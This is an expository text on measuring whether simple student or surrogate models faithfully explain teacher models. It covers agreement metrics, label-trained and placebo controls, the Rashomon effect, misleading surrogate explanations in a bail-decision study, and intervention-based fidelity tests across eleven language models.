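| Data set | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors independent | Highest possible agreement | Observed agreement | Error consistency | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 66.3% | 71.9% | 97.3% | 94.1% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
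| Promoters | 78.2% | 80.5% | 97.0% | 85.7% | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Protein coding | 85.5% | 86.5% | 97.3% | 92.4% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Voting | 83.0% | 84.4% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Raw agreement differs by less than two percentage points between heart disease and protein coding, but error consistency for protein coding is little more than half that for heart disease. The protein-coding models are so accurate that they would agree 86.5% of the time even if their errors were independent. On promoters, the tree agrees with the network only about five percentage points more often than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

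These scores are approximate because they multiply averages, and a product of averages can differ from the average of the products. Craven and Shavlik split each data set into ten parts (four for protein coding), tested on each part in turn and published the averages. The highest and lowest possible rates are still valid when calculated from averages. Treating the pooled test cases as one sample gives rough 95% intervals of 0.69 to 0.88 for heart disease and 0.14 to 0.39 for promoters, so sampling error does not explain the difference between those two.

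An evaluator who has the individual predictions can get a better interval by bootstrapping, as Klein and colleagues recommend. The evaluator draws n cases at random with replacement, keeping each case's two predictions together, and recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. In their simulations the intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, so they suggest using at least 1,000. They also advise testing at accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%, because accurate models leave few errors to compare. If one model makes no errors, the score is zero whatever the other does. Many teachers are more than 90% accurate, including three of the four in the table, and for them the interval matters more than the score.

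Unequal accuracies also limit how high the score can go. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks and found error consistency close to zero on line drawings, which they took as a sign that people and networks use very different strategies. But people were right on about 87% of the drawings and the networks on about 23%. At those accuracies, error consistency cannot exceed roughly 0.08, so it would have been near zero even if the errors had overlapped as much as possible. The same problem arises when a student is much less accurate than its teacher, so an evaluator should report the highest possible score alongside the measured one.

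A score above zero also doesn't prove that the student copied anything, because some cases are hard for any model trained on similar data. The networks in the same study made errors that were more consistent with one another than people's errors were, although no network had learned from another.

### Many labels and unsure models

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If the teacher calls a wolf a husky and the student calls it a sofa, the case counts as a match because both are wrong. Error consistency also ignores how sure each model was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure designed to fix both problems when comparing language models on multiple-choice questions.

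CAPA replaces A with the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

A′ = (1/n) Σ Σₖ fₖ(x) gₖ(x).

For the chance term, let p and q be the average probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the correct answer. With K possible answers,

E′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(K − 1),

and CAPA = (A′ − E′)/(1 − E′). The division by K − 1 assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. With ten labels and two models that are certain of every answer and 70% accurate, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50, compared with 0.58 in error consistency. With two labels and models that are certain of every answer, CAPA and error consistency are the same.

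Goel and colleagues give an example with two models and two questions, each with two options. On question 1, one model assigns the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.7 and 0.3. On question 2, they assign 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer is the first option on question 1 and the second option on question 2, so both models get question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and their error consistency is 1, the maximum. A′ is 0.61, p and q are both 0.55, and E′ is 0.505, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

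CAPA can rank an overconfident student above an exact copy of the teacher. Suppose the teacher always gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" is correct 60% of the time. A student with identical probabilities scores 0.04, while a student that always gives "yes" a probability of 1 scores 0.19. The copy scores lower because random draws from two unsure models often differ, even when the models are identical. Squared difference is better for checking whether a student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty, because an exact copy always gets the best score, zero. CAPA's assumption about wrong answers also inflates students' scores. Most image models confuse wolves with huskies more than with sofas, and sharing this confusion with the teacher raises a student's score even if the student didn't copy it.

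### Skill compared with a reference

A squared difference of 0.05 is hard to judge on its own, because a student of a teacher whose probabilities barely vary could achieve it by always giving the same answer. Burger's skill score compares the student with an explicit reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(student)/D(reference),

where both disagreements are with the same teacher on the same inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, a student no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the half-moon experiment, Burger's reference always gave the teacher's average probability over the inputs used to fit the student. The students had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the explained point. Near the case that the explanation was about, they removed roughly a quarter of the constant's error.

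Error consistency has the same form. It compares the student with a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but makes errors independently of the teacher. Unrelated models often share errors, so this baseline is easy to beat, and an evaluator can use a real model instead.

### The control: a student that never saw the teacher

Every report of agreement should include a control, which is a second readable model of the same type and size as the student, trained on the same cases with their true labels. The evaluator tests both models on the same held-out inputs and reports each model's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher.

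Suppose a tree trained to copy a network agrees with it on 93% of cases. If the control agrees with the network on 92%, nearly all of the tree's agreement comes from the tree and the network learning the same task. The tree may still predict the network's output well, but training without the network would have produced almost the same tree, so the 93% is poor evidence that the tree captures anything specific to the network. If the control agrees on only 84%, copying has more than halved the disagreement, from 16% to 7%. The skill score, with D as the share of differing labels and the control as the reference, is 0.13 for the 92% control and 0.56 for the 84% control. The evaluator should bootstrap the difference between the two agreement rates, using the same resampled cases for both models.

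Craven and Shavlik trained comparison trees on the true labels but published only their accuracies, not their agreement with the network. The accuracies still limit how high that agreement could have been. On heart disease, the C4.5 tree was 71.0% accurate and the network 84.5%, so they could not have agreed on more than 86.5% of patients. The limit for the ID2-of-3 tree is 90.1%. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1%, which is above both limits, so it learned something specific to the network. On voting, TREPAN's 95.9% is just above the ID2-of-3 tree's limit of 95.6% but below the C4.5 tree's limit of 97.0%, so the C4.5 tree may have agreed with the network as often as TREPAN's did. On promoters and protein coding, both limits are above TREPAN's rates, so the accuracies don't show whether TREPAN's trees agreed with the network more than the comparison trees did.

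Those comparisons also gave TREPAN an advantage unrelated to the quality of the network's judgement. TREPAN could use the network's labels for artificial patients, who have no true outcomes to learn from. An evaluator can separate this advantage from the effect of the network's judgement by training another student on the network's labels for the real cases only.

This comparison depends heavily on the amount of data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical neural students, one on a teacher's outputs and the other on true labels. Using the teacher's outputs raised accuracy from 74.4% to 76.5% with the full CIFAR-100 training set, and from 35.4% to 60.8% with a tenth of it. Much of the larger gain probably reflects the teacher's own training on the full set, since its outputs pass on information from photographs that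 the other student never saw. Softening the true labels, by moving some probability evenly to the other categories, added only 0.4 points.

Training on a teacher's outputs can also make a student less accurate than training on the true labels would. On a collection of food photographs, the teacher was 70.8% accurate, students trained on its outputs reached 75.1%, and students trained on the true labels reached 81.8%. The true labels were therefore better for training a food classifier, but explaining the teacher would still require a student trained on its outputs.

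The benefit may also appear in the probabilities. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It was about 0.06 for tree ensembles that had learned from large pretrained models and 0.09 for standard tree ensembles. The neural students did not have this advantage, so a control of a different model type from the student would be misleading.

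Stanton and colleagues tested students of a different teacher, and these students can serve as another control. If they agree with the original teacher as often as the original teacher's own students do, then its own students learned the task without picking up its individual habits.

### When a close copy loses what the teacher gained

Eshbaugh applied the label-trained control to networks that predict amounts, with linear models as the students. The linearity score is the R² of the best linear student g against the network f:

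λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E here stands for an average over inputs. This is the skill score again, with the network's average output as the reference. A λ near 1 means that a linear model reproduces the network almost completely, and a λ near 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

As a check, Eshbaugh generated noisy data from the curve y = x sin x. The network's R² on the data was 0.98, while the linear student and the linear control both scored about −0.01. λ was also −0.01, which is the correct result because no linear model could describe this network.

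In the insurance example, the student matched the network closely, with a λ of 0.92, but its R² on true costs was 0.11 below the control's. The network's R² was 0.87, which was 0.09 above the control's, so the student captured none of the network's advantage over a straight line. That advantage was in the 8% of the network's variation that the student missed.

It is less certain that the student did worse than the control. If all the models had been fitted and scored on the same cases, the gap of 0.11 between control and student would equal the part of the network's error that a linear model can predict. The network's total error was only 0.13, so adding a linear correction would have raised its R² to 0.98, which is implausibly high for medical bills. The models were probably fitted and scored on different cases, and the accuracy lost by copying may be smaller than the figures suggest. Eshbaugh's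 abstract mentions several cases in which students did worse than linear controls, but insurance is the only one in the published results.

On the cases used for fitting, a linear student trained on a teacher's predictions can at best match one trained on the true outcomes, because least squares already finds the linear model with the smallest error on those outcomes. Tree learners choose one test at a time and can settle on a poor tree, so a teacher can help them, and TREPAN's trees did beat their controls. Among much larger models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how often language-model students agreed with their teachers and how well they did on the tasks.

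## Why two models can agree while their reasons differ

A student can agree with its teacher far more often than a control trained on the true labels does, yet base its predictions on different features than the teacher uses.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Accurate models agree often whatever their methods, just as two doctors can agree that an arm is broken although one looked at an X-ray and the other felt the bone. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree ensembles and one linear model on the true labels of each of 24 data sets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. All five made the same prediction on 68.3% of test cases, although none had learned from another. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 36%. (That estimate is crude, because it uses averages over data sets of very different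 difficulty.)

Easy cases raise agreement further. Suppose 80% of loan applicants are so clearly safe or risky that any competent model gets them right, and on the other 20% two models' answers are independent coin tosses. Each model is then 90% accurate, and they agree on 90% of applicants (all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones). Their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, the same as for TREPAN's tree on protein coding, even though their answers on the hard cases are unrelated.

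Their reasons may differ on the easy cases too. A case is often easy because several features point to the same answer, and each model can rely on a different one. In the breast-cancer data that Burger used, for instance, a rule about the radius of a cell nucleus would give almost the same answers as a rule about its perimeter.

### Two features that nearly always coincide

Suppose a bank records two yes/no features for each applicant: whether the person missed a payment in the past year, and whether the file contains a reminder letter. The teacher refuses everyone who missed a payment and ignores letters. The student refuses everyone with a letter and ignores payments. Here are 1,000 invented applicants:

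| | Letter on file | No letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 190 | 30 | 220 |
| No missed payment | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The two features coincide for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so the models agree on 95% of them, although they share no features. Correcting for chance and accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. Cohen's kappa is 0.85, and agreement on refusals is 88%. If the teacher is right about 850 applicants and the student about 840, error consistency is 0.81, slightly higher than for TREPAN on heart disease. Testing 100,000 applicants instead would narrow the interval around 95%, but the evaluator would learn nothing more about the models' reasons.

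The difference matters to a refused applicant. Someone who is told that the letter was the problem might persuade the lender to withdraw it, then apply again and still be refused.

Records of past cases can reveal part of this. Both rules give the same answer for the 950 applicants whose features coincide, so those cases don't show which feature either model uses. For the other 50, the teacher's prediction always follows the missed payment and not the letter, so the evaluator can rule out a teacher that uses only letters. But the evaluator still can't conclude that the teacher uses missed payments. If the lender charges a late fee after every missed payment, the fee coincides with the missed payment for all 1,000 applicants, and the teacher might be using the fee instead. To separate the two, the evaluator has to change one feature at a time and see whether the prediction changes.

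### A perfect student can still mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a student can mislead people even if it agrees with its teacher on every case. Their proof uses two numerical features: x₁, which is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂, which always equals x₁. The teacher predicts 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the student predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they agree on every input that can occur. If people would object to the use of x₂ but accept the use of x₁, the student makes an objectionable teacher look acceptable. A second theorem extends this result to imperfect agreement, provided a model can reconstruct the objectionable feature fairly well from the acceptable ones.

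They then tested how people respond, using US bail records on about 32,000 defendants. The 47 participants were law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They most often named race and gender as features a model should not use, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court as features it should use. The classifier in the experiment used race and gender but neither of the other two.

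Forty-one participants saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three student models, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A student with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A student with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
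| A student with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The classifier was the same in every row. Participants who saw the last student were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its actual rules. That ratio is very imprecise because each group had only about ten people, but a difference between one in ten and almost nine in ten is too large to be due to chance. All participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a follow-up, six other participants could explore several explanations of the same classifier, and only one participant trusted it.

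An evaluator who had all three students could have noticed that the one using race and gender agreed with the classifier most often, by 0.7 percentage points. Someone who received only the last student and its 98.2% agreement would have had no reason for suspicion.

### One teacher, many students

Three students that agree with a teacher about equally well and name different features are nothing unusual. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of several models that predict about equally well but offer different explanations. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.) A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some tolerance ε of the best model's error. For students, error means disagreement with the teacher, so the set is

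{S : D(S) ≤ D(best student) + ε}.

If the best small tree agrees with the teacher on 95% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every small tree that agrees on at least 94%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the extent to which such models rely on different features.

Nobody can normally list the whole set for neural networks, but it is possible for small decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gave the first complete lists for real data sets, using an algorithm that skips large parts of the search space after proving they contain no good trees. An evaluator could run the same kind of search on the teacher's labels instead of the true ones, then count how many of the trees use each feature. If every tree uses a feature, no small tree can match the teacher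 this well without it. If only some trees use it, agreement gives little reason to believe that the teacher depends on it.

People who explain a model with a single tree usually assume that features that appear high up and often in the student are important in the teacher. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) states this assumption openly and supports it with simulated data in which four features determine the outcome and eight are noise. A tree can easily leave out noise, but choosing correctly between a feature the teacher uses and a close substitute is much harder. The simulation did not test this because it contained no substitutes.

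Even the choice of one tree may depend on luck. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that a small change in the sample can change a test near the top of a tree, and with it everything below. Their remedy is to generate more cases for the teacher to label until a fresh sample would very probably lead to the same test. Suppose n cases leave a probability p that a fresh sample would favour a rival test, and the evaluator will accept a probability α. The sample then has to grow to about

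n × (z(α)/z(p))²,

where z(p) is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. With 1,000 cases, p = 0.20 and α = 0.05, the evaluator needs about 3,800 cases. If the two tests are almost equally good and p is 0.45, the number rises to about 171,000.

Zhou and colleagues say that an unstable tree may be acceptable if it replaces the teacher, because its rules then produce the decisions. A tree that is supposed to describe the teacher has to be reproducible, but that is not enough. With a huge sample, an evaluator will select the same tree every time, even if a rival tree that uses a different feature describes the teacher practically as well, agreeing with it only 0.1 percentage points less often.

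Preferring simpler students doesn't always single out one explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies a yes/no input to two internal places, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either contains "yes". A description that mentions only A reproduces every output, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally short, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. Both descriptions are also incomplete, because the network uses both places. When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

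### How often models that agree use different features

Thackshanaramana B measured how often this happens. For test cases on which all five models agreed, the study used SHAP to divide each model's output among the features according to their contributions. It then ranked the features for each model and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the correlation was below 0.5. On the 20 data sets with results for the three highest-ranked features, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three, and 8.0% had none in common.

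A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The last row is closest to the usual situation, in which a tree is used to explain a neural network. The study attributes most of the difference between kinds of model to what each can represent. Suppose debt matters only for applicants with low incomes. A tree can test income first and debt afterwards, but a linear model has to give debt the same weight for everybody, and more data would not remove that difference. The study's main evidence for this cause is that two runs of one tree-based program with different random seeds produced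 identical rankings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the program makes no random choices with its default settings, so the runs probably produced two copies of one model. The row for pairs of neural networks also shows that models of the same kind can differ greatly.

These percentages don't apply directly to students, because the models all learned from true labels and a student trained to copy a teacher might resemble it more. Two models can also give the same label with different probabilities. SHAP divides the underlying score among the features, so part of the difference in explanations comes from differences in output that label agreement ignores. The rank correlation counts unimportant features as much as important ones, so the figures for the top three are more useful.

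The differences can affect an audit. A tree ensemble and a linear model made the same income prediction for each of 200 people in US census data, but the models' three most important features were not the same for 199 of them. The tree ensemble mostly relied on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the linear model mostly relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex near the top only for the linear model.

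Averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models for a single case can help find the cases most at risk. When the average was above 0.7, a model left out of the calculation gave a matching explanation 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. An evaluator could do the same with several students of one teacher. A high average would show that the explanation does not depend on the choice of student, but not that it is true of the teacher. For example, if the bank's records include reminder letters but not missed payments, every student may rely on the letters and so give a wrong explanation of the teacher.

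### Rudin's argument and COMPAS

Rudin concludes that an explanation produced by a student "must be wrong". A student completely faithful to the teacher's computation would equal the teacher, and then nobody would need the teacher. Any other student departs from the teacher somewhere, and a user who can't tell where can't trust any of its explanations. Rudin considers it a more important problem that the student can use different features from the teacher.

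The two complaints are distinct in the example with x₁ and x₂, where the student gets every output right but is always wrong about the reason. A bank could let such a student make the decisions in place of the teacher, which is close to what Rudin recommends. The student's rule would then be the true reason for each decision.

Rudin's main example is ProPublica's claim that COMPAS, a risk score used by courts, depends on race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, and that model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and that its scores may be related to race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

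An invented example shows how a linear student can go wrong. The teacher scores four defendants by age alone, and its scores fall steeply at young ages and slowly at older ones. The student is the linear model of age and group that best fits the teacher's scores.

| Group | Age | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 6.8 |
| A | 30 | 4 | 5.2 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 4.6 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 1.4 |

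The student accounts for 81% of the variation in the teacher's scores. It also gives members of group A 0.6 points more than members of group B of the same age, although the teacher gives 30-year-olds in both groups the same score. The student fits a straight line to age, so it cannot match the teacher's curve. Because group A is younger on average, the student uses group membership to correct part of the resulting error.

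COMPAS could therefore ignore race and still produce ProPublica's result, though the result doesn't show that it does. The score uses more than 130 factors, and outsiders don't know how it combines them. Its average could be higher for one group even if race isn't an input, and a student might describe that pattern correctly. Rudin suggests calling such students "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would keep the finding about outcomes without claiming to show how COMPAS works.

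COMPAS also shows that equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models share the same reasons. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The last two rules depend on criminal history, but according to Rudin, COMPAS does not seem to depend on it heavily.

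### Are students like the simplified models of science?

Some philosophers think Rudin's argument would also rule out the false models that scientists learn from all the time. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares students to idealised models, which are deliberately inaccurate. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. The van der Waals equation includes the interactions and is more accurate, but someone who learns the simpler law still understands something about how gases behave. Similarly, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it helps explain how sharing can benefit each bat in the long run.

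Fleisher sets out the objection in three premises: students compute something different from the teacher, they reproduce its predictions imperfectly, and anything with both defects probably gives little understanding of the teacher. Fleisher accepts the first two but rejects the third, since the gas law has both defects and still gives understanding. A model can be useful if its falsehoods help people understand. They can make the model simple enough to grasp, mark the factors that make no important difference by setting their effect to zero, or remove real influences to isolate the one of interest. Fleisher argues that LIME does all three. When it greys out the background of a photograph, it indicates that the background hardly affected the label.

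Students can be useful even though every one of them is wrong somewhere. Engineers still use the ideal gas law, which fails at high pressures, because they know roughly where it fails. A student with 90% agreement can be useful in the same way if its user can identify the other 10%. Anyone who can query the teacher about the case at hand can do this.

The answer works less well for the complaint about features. In the bank example, the simple student predicts 95% of the teacher's decisions but sets the effect of missed payments, the only feature the teacher uses, to zero. Physicists can ignore molecular interactions because measurements on real gases have shown that these interactions have little effect under ordinary conditions. An agreement rate provides no comparable evidence about the features a student leaves out. Fleisher's own account of understanding requires causal information about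 how the output would change if somebody changed a feature. LIME comes closer to providing this than a tree fitted to past cases does, because it alters the input and records the teacher's response.

Fleisher accepts that a student needs support, as any scientific model does, and that many current methods may not have it. Different methods often attribute the same decision to different features, which Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, considers one of the field's biggest difficulties. Scientists also use several models of the same thing, which is harmless if the models are used to answer different questions. But two students that give opposite answers about whether race affected a decision cannot both be right.

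Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good idealisation from a deceptive one, since both contain falsehoods. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model's makers later removed the assumption because it shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms. The assumption was false in a way that affected the comparison people wanted to make. By the same standard, a student that replaces race with a close substitute may be good enough for predicting how many defendants a court will detain, but it is useless for finding out whether the teacher discriminates.

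So the idealisation defence works when people use a student model to predict the teacher's output. Rudin's objection still applies to claims about which features the teacher uses, until somebody has tested whether it uses them.

### A placebo network

An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many statistical comparisons involved. Méloux and colleagues propose an equivalent check for neural networks. The evaluator keeps the network's design, replaces its trained parameters with random ones, applies the same explanation method, and sees whether the result looks just as good.

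To turn this into a statistical test, the evaluator chooses a score for the explanation, creates B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 20 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/21, or 0.19, so the explanation does not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty networks are just enough to pass that threshold, because the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

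The researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a film review was positive from the internal values at each layer. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish its results at any layer from those for 100 random versions of BERT. Random networks still pass on information about which words a review contains, and the classifier could learn from that. In a test on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones.

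The same check works for a student. The evaluator has each random network label the original cases, fits a tree to those labels, and compares these placebo trees with the real one. A random network may give nearly every case the same label, so the skill score, with a constant prediction as the reference, is a better measure here than raw agreement. The evaluator can also show the trees to doctors or loan officers without saying which one came from the trained network. If they find the placebo trees just as sensible, their approval of the real tree is not evidence that the network has learned anything about medicine or lending. A placebo tree may still describe its random network correctly, so a failed check casts doubt on how people interpret the tree, but not necessarily on how accurately the tree copies the network.

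Passing the check doesn't show that the student relies on the same features as the teacher. The control trained on true labels tests whether copying the teacher made a difference, and the placebo tests whether training the teacher made a difference. In the bank example, the teacher reliably refuses people who missed payments, which a random network would be unlikely to do. A student that relies on the wrong feature, reminder letters, would therefore probably still beat every placebo.

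## Testing whether the student's reasons are the teacher's reasons

An evaluator can test whether a student shares its teacher's reasons by changing part of an input and checking whether both models' outputs change in the same way. This kind of deliberate change, called an intervention, can separate two features that always occur together in the records, which counting matching labels cannot do.

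### Changing one feature at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the causal claim, such as "the bank's model refuses people because they missed a payment".
2. Change the part of the input that the claim mentions and leave everything else as it was.
3. Record each model's output before and after the change.
4. Compare the two movements, including their direction.

In the bank example, the teacher uses only missed payments and the student only reminder letters. Suppose the evaluator takes the same 1,000 applicants and reverses an entry in every file, from yes to no or from no to yes:

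| Entry reversed | Teacher's decisions that change | Student's decisions that change | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Missed payment only | 1,000 | 0 | 5% |
| Letter only | 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

Reversing the missed-payment entry changes all of the teacher's decisions and none of the student's. Testing a handful of applicants would have been enough to reveal this. Reversing both entries at once hides the difference, so the evaluator has to reverse them separately.

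The same test checks whether the teacher is using the late fee that the lender charges after every missed payment, rather than the missed payment itself. If it were, reversing the missed-payment entry and leaving the fee in place would not change its decisions.

Which entries the evaluator should change depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a refused applicant asks, "Would the bank have accepted me if I had paid on time?" Had the applicant paid on time, the lender would not have sent a letter, so the evaluator should change both the payment and letter entries, and the student gives the right answer. If the applicant asks whether having the letter withdrawn would help, the evaluator should change only the letter entry, and the student gives the wrong answer.

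### Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity

Most models output probabilities, so an intervention usually moves the output by some amount without reversing the decision. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, define two measures for this situation. Write ℓ(x) for a model's log-odds on input x, and

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without part i)

for the change when the evaluator deletes part i, which might be a sentence or a word. This change is the attribution of part i. With S for the student and T for the teacher,

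- prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)
- attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where r² is the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. The first pair of lists has one entry per input, and the second has one entry for every part of every input. A score of 1 means that a straight line converts one model's numbers into the other's exactly, and 0 means that a straight line is no help.

The squared correlation does not depend on scale. If deleting each of three sentences in turn changes the teacher's log-odds by 2, 0 and −1 and the student's by 1, 0 and −0.5, attribution fidelity is 1, although the student responds only half as strongly. An evaluator who cares about the size of the effects should also report the slope of the fitted line.

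Squaring also removes the sign, so two models that never respond to the same change can get a perfect score. Suppose the evaluator pools the payment-only and letter-only changes from the bank example and records only whether each decision changed, as 1 or 0. Exactly one model changes its decision in each case, so the correlation is −1 and r² is 1. If the evaluator records a new refusal as +1 and a new approval as −1, r² falls to 0.04. It is safest to keep the direction of every change and to check the correlation before squaring it.

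### Eleven language models

Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know whether studying an open language model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can help us learn about a closed one that outsiders can only query. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all now several generations old. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because their users cannot see the probabilities the test requires. Nobody had trained any of the 11 to copy another, so the results describe models that learned similar tasks separately and may not apply to a student trained on its teacher's outputs.

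The main test used 3,270 examples from BoolQ, a collection of short passages, each with a true-or-false question. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences of the question and instructions, which gave 27,516 deletions per model. They also deleted single words, using a random sample of 10,000. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, and the medians over those pairs were:

| Measure on BoolQ | Median r² |
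|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting words | 0.168 |

With sentence deletions, attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for every pair. Attribution fidelity ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, with the highest value between two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Across seven combinations of data set and deletion size, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

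A score of 0.451 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated responses would score. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among prompts for which each model had given the same answer, swapping only parts with the same role and position. The median after shuffling was 0.175. Nearly all of it came from the question, because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. When the researchers counted only sentences from the passage, the floor was 0.017 and the observed median was 0.404. To test whether two models use the same evidence, an evaluator should therefore leave the question and instructions out of the score.

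Attribution fidelity also has a ceiling, because some closed models give slightly different probabilities each time they run. If a model's attributions correlate at ρ between two runs, then attribution fidelity between models S and T cannot exceed ρ_S × ρ_T. The lowest ceiling was 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Dividing each pair's score by its own ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation explains almost none of the shortfall. It also doesn't explain the lower score for words, because the open models give identical results on every run and their median fell just as sharply, from 0.399 to 0.165.

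Missing probabilities are a bigger practical problem. The closed models' interfaces returned only the 19 most probable next words, so when a model was almost certain of "true", the probability of "false" was often missing. Chlenski and colleagues dropped those cases. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median between open and closed models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. Dropping the cases is better, but it excludes the inputs on which the closed model is most confident.

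### How much of the gap is agreement on the answer

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models agree on answers much more than on reasons. The gap looks different once the prompts are divided by their true answer:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
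| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears among prompts that share the same true answer. It reverses when those prompts are limited to ones both models get right, with prediction fidelity higher in only two or three of the 55 pairs.

Suppose two models each give log-odds of about +3 when the answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", and each adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. Among the "true" prompts, only the errors vary, and they are unrelated, so prediction fidelity is 0. If half of the prompts are "true" and half "false", the correlation across all prompts is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which gives a prediction fidelity of 0.81, all of it due to the distance between the two groups. Attributions are less affected, because subtracting the log-odds after a deletion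 from the log-odds before it cancels any constant that depends on the answer.

Pooled prediction fidelity therefore mostly measures whether two models pick the same answer. When they do, these models agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. Chlenski and colleagues offer the last two rows only as a diagnostic, and those rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat, because selecting prompts that both models get right reduces the variation in their log-odds. But attribution fidelity stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 in every row, so one model's responses leave roughly half of the variation in another's unexplained.

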